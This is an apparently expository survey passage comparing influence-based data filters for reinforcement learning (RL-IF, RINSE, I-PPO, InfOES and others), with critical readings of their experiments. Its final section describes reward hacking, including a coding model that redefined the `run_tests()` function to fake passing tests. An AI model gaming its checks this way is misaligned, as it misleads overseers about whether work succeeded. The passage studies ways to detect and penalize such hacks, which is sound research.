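The first term is the optimization effect. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, summed over the minibatch. $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights change.

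The term $B\,\Delta_0$ is the sampling effect, where $\Delta_0$ is the difference at the start of the current round, when the policy filled the buffer. A policy with different weights would have sampled each record $x$ with a different probability, and $B$ adjusts the gradients for that. This term is absent in the round that contains $z$, because the policy had already filled that buffer. At the end of the run, the RL-IF score is the dot product of $\nabla f(\theta)$ and $\Delta$.

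Suppose the policy has one weight, removing a record raises it by 0.10, and the next round has two gradient steps. The optimization factor is 0.9 and $B$ is 0.03. The difference is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.093 after one step and 0.9 × 0.093 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.0867 after two. Without the sampling effect, it would be 0.081 after two steps. If the slope of $f$ is −2, the score is about −0.17, so removing the record would have helped.

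Liu and colleagues compute every record's score in one pass by starting from $\nabla f$ at the end of the run and working backwards through the gradient steps. They do this because following every record forward would be slow.

### When the sampling effect is small

The sampling effect is the part unique to reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues argue that it is often small enough to ignore. They prove that over $N$ later rounds, including it changes the accumulated effect by at most a fraction

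$$(eN)^{\alpha}-1,\qquad \alpha=\frac{G\sqrt{L}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}$$

of a bound on the optimization effect. $G$ is the largest possible gradient, $\Lambda$ limits the curvature of the loss, and $L$ limits how sensitive the sampling probabilities are to the weights. With $\alpha=0.1$ and five rounds, the limit is about 30%. With $\alpha=1$ it is about 1,260%, which is no useful limit.

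The proof assumes that $\eta_0\Lambda<1$ and that the learning rate is $\eta_0/M$ in the next round, where $M$ is the number of gradient steps per round, then half of that, then a third, and so on. The paper, however, lists a single learning rate for each task, and its measurements on Ant don't satisfy $\eta_0\Lambda<1$. The curvature $\Lambda$ is about 2,400, the learning rate is 0.0001, and each round makes 20 passes over the data, so $M$ is at least 20 and $\eta_0\Lambda$ is at least 20 × 0.0001 × 2,400 = 4.8. The case for ignoring the sampling effect on Ant therefore rests on experiments.

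### Checking the scores against retraining

For Ant and HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, Liu and colleagues removed 100 random sets of 4,096 records from two consecutive rounds of training. They retrained 32 times without each set, sampling new data as the policy changed, and compared the average effect with the sum of the removed records' scores. In FrozenLake, they tested removing single records. The table gives rank correlations for the robots and ordinary correlations for FrozenLake.

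| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.06 | – |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

All the correlations for the two robots are low. RL-IF beat TracIn, but even its scores only weakly predict the effect of removing data. Suppose the same correlations hold for single records, and the scores and true effects both have bell-shaped distributions. With a correlation of 0.2, 64% of the lowest-scoring tenth of records would actually be worse than the median record, compared with about 54% for TracIn on Ant and 50% for random selection. (These percentages are a direct calculation, not a published result.) A filter can still benefit from such scores by removing many records at once, but it will discard many good ones.

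Including the sampling effect made no difference on the robots. In FrozenLake, it raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.69. The optimization-only version did slightly worse than TracIn there, but the standard errors are about 0.16, so the order of those two is uncertain. Nobody has run this check on a language model.

Noise in the retraining runs lowers every correlation in the table, so the scores may be somewhat better than they look. When Liu and colleagues kept the later buffers fixed, which removes much of that noise and the sampling effect, RL-IF agreed closely with retraining, and this agreement declined slowly over five rounds. TracIn agreed well over one round but not over more rounds.

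TracIn's poor results therefore come partly from testing it on a kind of influence it was not designed to estimate. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed several kinds of influence almost exactly on a small image classifier. The ranking of examples by their effect on one gradient step was nearly unrelated to the ranking by their effect after full re-optimization.

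The optimizer is probably another source of error. RL-IF's formulas assume plain gradient descent, but the Ant and HalfCheetah runs used Adam. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the error this mismatch causes in supervised training with AdamW, a variant of Adam, in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* The table gives rank correlations between the estimated and true effects of removing single examples.

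| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the formula to the optimizer roughly doubled most of these correlations. When Deng and colleagues trained small image classifiers with plain gradient descent, the AdamW formula did worse, so the gain came from the match. Errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removed example and the end of training. For choosing data during training, scoring examples by their effect over the next few steps matched or beat scoring them over the whole run. Deng and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

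*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper limit when training small language models on web text and arithmetic. Scores that covered 100 steps had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with retraining. Scores for a full run of about 30,000 steps had correlations of 0.17 and 0.22, close to RL-IF's, but 12 retraining runs per seed were too few to distinguish these from chance. A gradient dot product at a single checkpoint, the kind of score IIF uses, had a correlation near zero. Rankings also failed to carry over to runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimizer, so a record's score describes one particular run rather than the record's lasting quality.

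Choosing the highest-scoring examples can produce a poor training set even when the scores are accurate. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) tested influence scores for supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of datasets. The 1,000 highest-scoring examples all came from one dataset of maths problems and had prompts of similar length. Training on them gave 26.3% accuracy on grade-school maths, compared with 38.9% for a random selection. Spreading the selection across different kinds of examples fixed the problem. Dropping a few of the worst records is milder than keeping only the best, but it could also remove one kind of response more than others.

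### Filtering by rewinding

RINSE, the filter that Liu and colleagues built on RL-IF, needs to see later rounds before it can judge earlier ones. It works in windows:

1. Save the policy's weights and train normally for up to five rounds, keeping every buffer. If the average return falls, end the window early.
2. Score every record in the window by its effect on the window's last policy, ignoring the sampling effect.
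3. Delete a set share of the records with negative scores, starting with the most negative. The share was 10% in most tasks.
4. Restore the saved weights and retrain on the filtered buffers in their original order.
5. Start the next window from the retrained policy.

Retraining uses responses sampled by the original policy, even though by the fifth round the retrained policy has gone through four rounds of altered updates. If the deletions have removed a bad behavior, the later buffers may still contain many examples of it and few of the new behavior. RINSE adds a KL penalty to limit how far the policy drifts during retraining, but the data remain out of date.

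Reusing the buffers means that deleting a record can't change later buffers in the same window, so the sampling effect begins only with the next window. The optimization-only score is therefore a good match for what RINSE does, even in FrozenLake, where it predicts ordinary retraining less well.

In tests on Ant and HalfCheetah, results improved as the window grew to about five rounds, then leveled off or got slightly worse. Since RINSE rewinds and retrains at every window length, the improvement is good evidence that looking further ahead helps.

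### Fewer samples, but not always less time

Liu and colleagues compared RINSE with plain PPO and IIF on six control tasks, with three runs each. The table shows how much data and time each filter needed, as a percentage of what PPO needed, to reach 90%, 95% and 100% of PPO's best return. Each figure is an average over the three levels.

| Task | Data, IIF | Data, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
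|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86% | 75% | 110% | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 58% | 45% | 75% | 64% |
| LunarLander | 53% | 50% | 76% | 90% |
| BipedalWalker | 75% | 47% | 95% | 68% |
| Hopper | 72% | 64% | 95% | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 64% | 54% | 133% | 116% |

On every task, RINSE needed less data than IIF and reached the highest peak return. The paper reports that RINSE used 42.8% fewer rollouts than PPO on average, although the figures in the table average 44%. RINSE's largest gain in peak return was on Ant (1,643, compared with 862 for IIF and 734 for PPO), where its results also varied most between runs.

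The average time saving was only about 12%, because scoring and retraining added 62% to 128% to the time each round took. On Ant and FrozenLake, RINSE took longer than plain PPO.

This trade could suit language models better. In Ivison and colleagues' runs, generating responses took over 95% of the time, so tripling the time spent on everything else would lengthen a round by at most 10%. A 40% cut in the number of responses would then save nearly as much time. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since the backward pass needs the weights from every gradient step in the window.

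It is less clear how much of RINSE's gain comes from choosing the right records. On Ant, discarding any tested share of the negative records, from 5% to 100%, worked much better than plain PPO, so the exact choice seems to have mattered little. Rewinding and retraining with a different penalty might help on their own. A control that rewinds, deletes random records and retrains would test this. Liu and colleagues compared RINSE with random filtering, but do not say that those runs included the rewind. On HalfCheetah, runs that deleted half or all of the negative records ended below plain PPO, so the choice clearly mattered there.

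### Re-testing IIF

The same experiments also re-tested IIF. In FrozenLake, IIF took 133% of plain PPO's time, whereas Hu and colleagues had reported a 31% saving. Their figure counted only the time IIF took to match PPO's best return, but by that measure IIF still took 105% of PPO's time in the re-test. IIF's time savings also shrank on the other two tasks that both papers timed, from 44% to 20% in LunarLander and from 29% to 6% in BipedalWalker.

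The data savings held up much better. IIF needed 36% less data than PPO in the FrozenLake re-test, close to the average saving of 34% in the original paper. The filter still sped up learning per round, but dividing the time figure by the data figure suggests that each IIF round took about twice as long as a PPO round. In the original experiments, an IIF round was shorter than a PPO round, because scoring took only 0.11 seconds and dropping records saved about half a second of training.

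The most likely explanation is a slower implementation of the scoring step. Hu and colleagues used the ghost dot product, and the re-test may have lacked an equally efficient version. The hardware also differed. Four of the six people who wrote the RL-IF paper had worked on IIF, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause.

The versions of PPO differed too. Hu and colleagues used clipping, while Liu and colleagues replaced it with a KL penalty and set that penalty to zero in FrozenLake, so those runs had neither safeguard. This could change how fast the policy learns, but it would not make scoring slower. The 133% figure is also imprecise, since it comes from three runs and has a standard error of 26 percentage points. If IIF's scoring was unusually slow in these tests, they overstate RINSE's advantage over IIF in time but not in data.

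### The toxicity test

Liu and colleagues also repeated the toxicity experiment with GPT-Neo 2.7B. They trained small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, so saving the weights from every step takes less storage. Each round used 64 responses and 32 gradient steps, and RINSE used a lookahead of two rounds.

RINSE reached plain PPO's lowest test toxicity in less than a third of the time PPO took and less than half the time IIF took. Each RINSE training step took about 1.5 times as long as a PPO step, so RINSE must have needed less than a quarter as many steps as PPO. Its 64-step windows are within the range where Lee and colleagues found scores reliable, though they studied supervised training and a more exact method.

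IIF's lead over PPO was much smaller here than in the original IIF paper, where it matched PPO in 17% of PPO's time. Here, IIF dropped only 10% of the negative records instead of all of them. PPO also took 32 gradient steps per round instead of 1,024, so there was less training time to save.

The test toxicity scores have the same weakness as in the original experiment, because they too come from a detector built for Danish. RINSE also received a higher reward from the English classifier used in training, which offers some support but doesn't rule out reward hacking.

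Liu and colleagues checked whether the model had become bland, a question the IIF experiment left open, by comparing RINSE with plain PPO at the same level of toxicity. RINSE's text had a median perplexity of 43 under a separate language model, compared with 51 for PPO. This means it was slightly more predictable, which is a rough sign of fluency. It was also more varied, with 79% of its two-word sequences distinct, compared with 72% for PPO. These results make it less likely that RINSE lowered toxicity by producing broken or repetitive text, but they do not measure whether the responses were relevant or helpful.

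## Comparing responses with human-written reasoning

IIF and RINSE judge each episode against data from the policy itself, so an error that many advantages share can be mistaken for progress. Shu and colleagues' Influence-Guided PPO (I-PPO) instead judges episodes against a set of human-written solutions from outside the buffer. It keeps an episode only if training on it is expected to make those solutions more likely.

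### How I-PPO scores an episode

The buffer is the same size as in the running example, with eight responses to each of 64 questions. PPO computes rewards and advantages as usual, and then I-PPO adds four steps before the update:

1. It computes the policy's average supervised loss on a validation set of questions with worked solutions, and takes the gradient of that loss.
2. It computes the gradient of the PPO loss for each episode separately.
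3. It takes the dot product of the two gradients as the episode's score, and drops every episode with a negative score.
4. It multiplies the loss of each remaining episode by a weight proportional to its score.

In symbols, with $D$ as the validation set and $z_i$ as an episode,

$$\bar g_{\text{val}}=\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \text{Score}(z_i)=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{PPO}}(z_i)\cdot\bar g_{\text{val}}$$

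The weight is the score divided by the mean score of the episodes that remain. If four episodes score −0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.08, I-PPO drops the first and gives the others weights of 0.25, 0.75 and 2.

The score combines two quantities. At the start of a round, leaving aside the critic and entropy terms in the loss, a response with advantage $A_i$ has a score proportional to

$$A_i\,c_i,\qquad c_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\cdot h$$

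where $h$ is the average gradient of the human solutions' log-probability. The overlap $c_i$ is positive if making the response more likely would also make the human solutions more likely. The signs of the advantage and the overlap decide what happens to the episode.

| | Positive overlap | Negative overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Kept | Dropped |
| Negative advantage | Dropped | Kept |

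In the word problem where two arithmetic errors cancel out, the response has an advantage of 0.7, and I-PPO drops it only if its overlap with the human solutions is negative. I-PPO also drops a wrong answer that closely resembles a human solution. This keeps the good steps in a nearly correct response from being penalized, but it discards a kind of failure that can be especially informative.

Solutions to maths problems share much of their vocabulary and layout, so the overlap may be positive for most responses, right or wrong. The score would then usually have the same sign as the advantage, and I-PPO would act much like a filter that keeps correct responses and drops wrong ones. It can't be exactly that filter, because some wrong answers in the experiments had positive scores.

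The weights strengthen the role of the advantage further. Both the gradient and the weight grow in proportion to it, so a response's contribution grows with its square. Among responses with equal overlap, one with an advantage of 0.9 counts 81 times as much as one with 0.1, compared with nine times as much in plain PPO. (This is a direct calculation, not a published result.)

### Why PPO instead of GRPO

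Shu and colleagues chose PPO because GRPO computes each advantage from the rewards of the whole group. In the group of eight answers with two correct, the correct answers have advantages of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If the filter removes one correct answer and the code recomputes the average, the other correct answer's advantage rises to 2.45 and the wrong ones' advantages become −0.41. The removed response's own gradient does not reflect these changes.

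Computing the advantages before filtering and keeping them fixed during it avoids the problem. PPO needs the same simplification because whitening makes each advantage depend on the rest of the buffer, which is why Shu and colleagues treat the advantages as constants. The argument for a critic is therefore weaker than it first appears.

In *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) scored individual responses in GRPO. Their filter, InfOES, raised the average reward-model score from 2.90 to 3.05 for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and from 3.45 to 3.53 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The gains were 0.15 and 0.08, compared with 0.17 and 0.18 in PPO, so the filter still worked in GRPO, though less well for the larger model.

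### Accuracy results

Shu and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. They used five datasets, namely GSM8K (grade-school maths), CollegeMath, MATH, the physics problems in OlympiadBench, and ECQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday behavior). Apart from the KL penalty, the reward depended only on the final answer.

They generated eight responses per question and reported pass@8, per-response accuracy and majority vote. Per-response accuracy is the share of all responses that are correct, and majority vote is the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. The table shows some of the results, with PPO first and I-PPO second.

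| Model and dataset | Per-response | Majority vote | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, GSM8K | 55.7 → 68.3 | 70.7 → 74.8 | 87.6 → 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 59.1 → 69.9 | 69.5 → 71.2 | 85.5 → 86.0 |
| Rho-1B, GSM8K | 40.3 → 46.1 | 48.6 → 51.9 | 72.7 → 74.8 |
| Phi-3-4B, OlympiadBench | 15.5 → 24.2 | 20.9 → 24.3 | 40.3 → 43.5 |
| Phi-3-4B, ECQA | 71.0 → 76.8 | 74.4 → 74.3 | 86.2 → 86.2 |

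The main comparison tests I-PPO against PPO with five models on three datasets, using three measures, for a total of 45 comparisons. I-PPO's lead was statistically significant in 36 of them, made up of all 15 for per-response accuracy, 13 of 15 for majority vote and eight of 15 for pass@8. The average gain was 7.3 points in per-response accuracy, 3.1 in majority vote and 1.8 in pass@8.

These gains came mostly from answering more consistently. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B gave many more correct responses, but the share of questions it solved at least once in eight tries (pass@8) barely changed. Greater consistency still helps a user who asks only once. Pass@8 did not fall noticeably in any of the 15 settings, so I-PPO shows no sign of the loss of variety that training only on successes can cause, although that loss often appears only with many more than eight tries per question.

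The ECQA results are harder to trust. The prompt offered three options, so eight random guesses would include the right one 96% of the time, which makes pass@8 nearly meaningless. With I-PPO, per-response accuracy was higher than majority-vote accuracy for every model, although voting normally helps. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 78.2% and 70.8%. A gap that large would require the votes to be almost unanimous on questions the majority got right, and close on almost all the other questions that any response got right.

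### Five trainings or five evaluations?

The significance tests use standard errors from "five independent runs of the trained model", which suggests that Shu and colleagues trained each model once and evaluated it five times. They also attribute the variation in per-response accuracy to floating-point calculations, which fits repeated evaluation better than separate training. If each model was trained only once, the tests don't account for variation between training runs with different random seeds.

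The size of the errors suggests otherwise. If the five runs differed only in the answers sampled from the same model, with eight answers to each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the standard error should be at most about 0.2 points. The reported errors for the models trained with reinforcement learning range from 0.45 to 1.95 points, so either something other than sampling varied between runs or the evaluation used far fewer questions.

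In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) trained every configuration ten times, which gives a rough idea of how much separate training runs differ. Single-attempt accuracy on a 400-problem maths benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.9 points across runs. Those models solved under 10% of the problems, so the variation could be larger on an easier benchmark, but it would have to be several times larger to explain I-PPO's gains in per-response accuracy. Variation between runs could more easily explain the smaller gains in majority vote and pass@8.

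### Ablations and cost

The ablations on Rho-1B include a control that randomly discarded half of each buffer. It did worse than I-PPO, so training on fewer episodes doesn't by itself explain the gains. The comparison is imperfect because the control dropped a fixed share while I-PPO dropped more as training went on, and the control had no equivalent of I-PPO's weights.

The weights themselves matter, since giving all the remaining episodes equal weight lowered accuracy for all five models, mainly per-response and majority-vote accuracy. Randomly assigning weights with the same spread would show whether the benefit depends on which episodes get more weight.

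Shu and colleagues also reduced the validation set, which was normally the official validation split or 10% of the training data. Results were only somewhat worse with three quarters of the set and declined further with half. I-PPO therefore seems to need a substantial number of worked solutions.

Scoring took an average of 0.12 seconds per episode, or about a minute for a buffer of 512. This made early rounds slower than PPO's, but later rounds became faster as I-PPO dropped more episodes. Total training time was shorter, partly because training stops when no episodes with positive scores remain.

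For Rho-1B on GSM8K, most scores were positive during the first 100 steps. Between steps 200 and 300, negative scores outnumbered positive ones, and the scores clustered around zero. Shu and colleagues interpret this as convergence, since a model that has mastered the problems has little left to learn from its own answers.

Alternatively, the policy may have found solutions that differ from the human ones. Updates that raise accuracy could then make the human solutions less likely, and I-PPO would count those updates as harmful. Continuing with plain PPO from the point where I-PPO stopped would distinguish the two explanations, because a further rise in accuracy would mean that I-PPO had stopped too early.

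### A fair baseline

During reinforcement learning, the only feedback in plain PPO is whether the model's final answers are right. I-PPO also uses complete human solutions in every round, so some of its advantage could come from this extra data rather than from filtering.

The simplest way to use the same data is to add the validation solutions' supervised loss to PPO's loss. I-PPO already has a similar effect. Every episode the filter keeps has a positive dot product with the validation gradient, so a small step of plain gradient descent on those episodes makes the human solutions more likely. This doesn't hold exactly for AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, because it rescales the gradient. Adding the loss directly would need one extra gradient per round instead of 512, and if it worked as well, the filter would be unnecessary.

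A second baseline would fine-tune the starting model on the validation solutions and then run plain PPO. The comparison with the supervised starting models measures how much reinforcement learning adds, so it does not show what the validation solutions add to PPO.

*GradAlign* selects whole training problems for GRPO, favoring those whose gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient on a small validation set. In a related control, training directly on the validation problems gave higher accuracy on those problems but lower accuracy on the test sets. A small validation set can therefore be more useful for choosing data than as training data. But the control trained only on the validation problems, so adding them to the selected problems might still help. It also used reinforcement learning instead of human-written solutions.

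The I-PPO paper's comparison with a process reward model is fairer, because that model also uses outside information about reasoning steps. PPO with a process reward model trained for maths came close to I-PPO on the maths datasets but did poorly on OlympiadBench and ECQA. I-PPO's practical advantage is that it can work in any area with enough worked solutions and doesn't require training a separate model to judge steps.

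### Does the filter detect faulty reasoning?

Shu and colleagues argue that I-PPO can find responses that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which a reward for the final answer cannot do. In one example, angle A of a triangle is 60°, angle B is twice angle C, and the task is to find B. The policy first doubled A to get B = 120°. It then calculated C as 180 − 60 − 120, which is zero, but wrote 40, and doubled that to get the correct answer, B = 80°. I-PPO gave this response a score of −0.0004 and dropped it.

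To see how common such cases were, they read a random 10% of the correct responses and identified three patterns: wrong steps that lead to a right answer, nonsensical reasoning, and shortcuts that skip steps. GPT-4o then classified all the correct responses. Its labels matched human judgements on 93 of 100 responses.

The table shows the percentage of correct maths responses that contain wrong steps or shortcuts. The first figure in each cell is for responses that I-PPO dropped, and the second is for those it kept.

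| Model | Wrong steps | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 9.1 / 3.6 | 30.4 / 18.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.5 / 1.8 | 28.1 / 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.7 / 0.6 | 25.7 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-4B | 1.9 / 0.6 | 23.1 / 10.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2.1 / 0.8 | 27.3 / 11.4 |

Both patterns were more common among the dropped responses for every model, so the score partly reflects the quality of the reasoning. Nonsensical reasoning was rare and appeared only in dropped responses.

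However, the score is a weak detector of bad reasoning. Even for Rho-1B, GPT-4o found no problem in 59% of the correct responses that I-PPO dropped, and for LLaMA-3-8B the figure was 71%. These percentages also don't show how much of the bad reasoning the filter removed, because that depends on how many correct responses it kept. For Rho-1B, I-PPO removed 72% of the correct responses with wrong steps if it kept as many correct responses as it dropped, but only 46% if it kept three times as many.

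Many of the shortcuts are valid. In one question, a pet shop has cats and dogs in the ratio 2:3, and there are 14 cats. The response restates the ratio and concludes that there are 21 dogs, which is correct and easy to check. Another response solves a quadratic problem by setting the discriminant to zero and leaves out only some routine algebra. It scored −0.0547, over 100 times as far below zero as the nonsensical triangle solution. Scores from different models or stages of training may not be comparable, but these examples give no sign that worse reasoning gets a lower score.

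GPT-4o's labels add some uncertainty too. For the four larger models, it labeled under 4% of correct responses as having wrong steps, which is lower than the 7% rate at which its labels disagreed with people's. In three of the four published disagreements, it had labeled a sound response as having wrong steps. Its prompt did not include the influence scores, so its mistakes would affect both groups equally unless they were more common for certain styles, such as very brief answers.

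The pattern may also have a simpler cause. A correct response to an easy question can have a slightly negative advantage. If the critic predicts 0.99 and the KL penalty reduces the reward from 1 to 0.95, the advantage is −0.04. I-PPO would then drop the response if it resembled the human solutions. Policies may skip more steps on easy questions, so shortcuts could be more common among dropped responses even if the score did not detect them. Comparing only responses with positive advantages would test this.

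Shu and colleagues also looked for differences in style using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text representations into a small number of recognizable features. The most common features in high-scoring responses included explicit step-by-step arithmetic and a final answer on its own line in the required format, while those in low-scoring responses included misapplied percentages and confused ratios. So the score seems to reflect presentation as well as correctness.

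The paper describes the flawed responses as unfaithful, which in research on reasoning models usually means that the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer. But GPT-4o could judge only whether the steps supported the answer. A response with flawless steps could still be a justification written after the fact, and the filter would have no obvious way to detect this. The analysis also compares dropped and kept responses within I-PPO's training, so it does not show whether the final model reasons more soundly than one trained with plain PPO.

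### Valid but unusual solutions

A target based on human solutions could penalize a correct method that people rarely use. The best evidence on this comes from Zheng and colleagues' GAR method, which doesn't filter responses but rewards correct ones for resembling an expert solution to the same problem. GAR measures this resemblance as the cosine between two gradient-based vectors computed at the model's output layer.

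Zheng and colleagues chose six problems that have more than one standard solution. Correct responses averaged a cosine of 0.45 when they used the expert's method and 0.13 when they used another. In one problem about an equilateral triangle, the expert rotated complex numbers. Responses that did the same scored 0.52, while equally correct ones based on distances scored 0.11.

If I-PPO's overlaps followed the same pattern, I-PPO would keep the alternative solutions, because 0.13 is positive, but give them less than a third of the weight. The comparison is loose because I-PPO averages the gradient over all the validation solutions. That average may blur the difference between methods for any one problem and depend more on a general style of explanation.

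GAR can even make a correct method less likely. If all 16 responses to a problem are correct and half use the expert's method, GAR gives those eight a bonus that raises their reward from 1 to about 1.08. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, so by direct calculation the advantages become 1 for the expert's method and −1 for the alternative, however small the bonus was. The alternative solutions get the same penalty as wrong answers in a group that was half right. Zheng and colleagues prove that GAR never reduces the reward of a correct response, but their guarantee does not cover the advantage.

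GAR nevertheless raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 400-problem benchmark from 7.0% to 8.1% with a single attempt and from 31.1% to 33.7% over 16 attempts. Favoring the expert's methods therefore didn't reduce the number of problems the model could solve. The plain GRPO baseline, like plain PPO in the I-PPO experiments, had no access to the expert solutions.

When Zheng and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and kept only the bonus for resembling human reasoning, accuracy fell well below that of ordinary training.

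### Targets that don't require human solutions

No independent team appears to have replicated I-PPO, but several related methods test parts of the idea with different targets. *GradAlign* needs only validation problems with known answers. The policy attempts these problems, and the method's target is the update direction that would raise the policy's accuracy on them. An unusual solution therefore counts as helpful if learning it should lead to more correct answers.

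In one test, *GradAlign* trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, half of which gave random rewards. At the start, 18% of the problems it selected had random rewards, compared with 50% for random selection. A filter that preferred problems with success rates near 50% chose 82% from the random-reward half, because random rewards make a problem look moderately difficult. After 100 steps, average accuracy on the test sets was 44.4% with GradAlign and 37.2% with random selection.

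GradAlign also worked with few validation problems. In a test on number puzzles, it reached 32.7% accuracy with ten validation problems and 34.0% with 100, compared with 10.4% for random selection. It adds about 65% to the computation, and it will choose the wrong problems if the validation set doesn't represent the task. The cosine also worked better than the dot product when rewards were noisy, so I-PPO, which uses the dot product, might benefit from switching.

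*Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also scores training examples instead of individual responses. Its method estimates how the final reward would change if an example were removed.

InfOES is closer to RLHF because it filters individual responses during training for harmlessness or helpfulness with a learned reward model. Its target comes from only eight validation prompts. The policy answers them, and the reward model scores the answers. InfOES then drops the 15% of episodes in the buffer whose gradients most oppose making the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

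When Gong and colleagues trained TinyLlama-1.1B on dialogue prompts, PPO raised its harmlessness score from about −3.1 to 3.94, while InfOES reached 4.14 and random selection reached 3.35. Across all their settings, InfOES needed about 20% fewer steps to match the best result of ordinary training.

A separate test compared training TinyLlama on different quarters of the data. The quarter with the lowest influence scores left the model's score at −4.49, worse than before training. A random quarter gave −2.04, and the quarter with the highest influence scores gave −1.76. The influence scores therefore identified harmful episodes more clearly than especially useful ones.

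Unlike a reward filter, InfOES can keep bad responses that are useful for training. In one example, a user asked which car parts to steal, and the policy suggested some. The reward model scored the response −4.4, but InfOES kept it because penalizing it would help make the policy less harmful. In another example, the policy advised a user against humiliating someone with a joke. The reward model scored this reasonable answer −1.0, and InfOES dropped it.

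Part of InfOES's benefit came from dropping responses unrelated to harmlessness, such as an attempt at an algebra problem. It gained most on a mixture that included maths and programming. This filtering suits a run that aims only for harmlessness, but an assistant needs those skills too. The main results are reward-model scores, which are weaker evidence of safety than human judgements.

*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynamic Trajectory Valuation, which needs no validation set. It compares each episode's gradient with an average over the current minibatch. As in Hu and colleagues' IIF, that average includes the episode itself, which biases the comparison. I-PPO avoids this bias because no episode contributes to its own target. Jia and colleagues also tested a version that leaves each episode out of its own average, and it did better in most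 of their experiments with PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization.

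## Removing responses that exploit the reward

A gradient-based filter can drop a high-scoring response if its update works against the target, while most simpler filters would keep it. A reward hack earns a high score without doing what the reward's designers intended, so a filter that removes low-reward responses keeps it, and best-of-$N$ selection may train only on such responses. A filter that removes responses with small-magnitude advantages also keeps it, unless the critic already predicts the high score. These simpler filters treat an unsafe answer that the reward model overrates the same way.

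Catching responses that exploit the reward takes a separate detector, perhaps a program that looks for tampering or a second language model that reads each response. Once the detector flags a response, the training code can keep it, discard it, or subtract a penalty from its reward.

### Three treatments of one hack

Suppose a policy answers a prompt in three equally likely ways. A hack scores 1, an honest partial answer scores 0.5 and a failure scores 0. As in the earlier three-response example, the policy has one logit for each response, and the baseline is the mean reward. The table gives each response's advantage, then the expected gradient on the hack's logit. (This is a direct calculation, not a published result.)

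| Treatment of the hack | Hack | Honest answer | Failure | Gradient on hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it in | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.167 |
| Discard it, keep the old baseline | – | 0 | −0.50 | +0.056 |
| Discard it, recompute the baseline | – | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 | −0.17 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.056 |
| Penalty of 2 | −0.83 | 0.67 | 0.17 | −0.278 |

When the hack is kept, the honest answer's reward equals the mean, so its advantage is 0. Discarding the hack and recomputing the baseline lowers the mean to 0.25 and gives the honest answer an advantage of 0.25. Only the penalty makes the hack less likely. Discarding the hack neither raises nor lowers its probability, so the policy will hack about as often in the next round.

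If the code discards the hack but keeps the old baseline, the hack's probability still rises a third as much as if the hack had stayed in. This is because training makes the failure less likely, and the other two responses share the probability it loses. This can happen in PPO when the critic trains on the raw rewards, and it gets worse as the policy hacks more often. If the policy hacks 80% of the time and produces the honest answer and the failure 10% of the time each, the average raw reward is 0.85, so the honest answer has an advantage of −0.35 and the failure −0.85. Training on those two alone makes both less likely and the hack more likely.

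Training the critic on the whole buffer, which works for other filters, is therefore a mistake here unless the hacks' rewards are corrected first. If the critic is trained with a reward of 0 for each hack, the remaining responses beat the baseline on average, and the update slightly discourages the hack. Leaving the hacks out of the critic's data as well would stop the update from favoring the hack but would not discourage it.

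### Perfect detection in a coding task

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared discarding responses that exploit the reward with penalizing them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems. The prompt named the function that would evaluate the solution, `run_tests()`, and a response could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. Passing the tests earned a reward of 3, and correctly formatted code earned another 0.5.

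Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. After 200 steps with no intervention, it hacked in 79% of responses to test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

With a perfect detector, which ran the real tests, a penalty of 3 kept hacking at about 0%, and discarding flagged responses kept it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that were better at programming than those trained without the loophole. Discarding seemed almost as effective as penalizing, but each result came from only three runs, and hacking was still rising slowly in some of the discarding runs.

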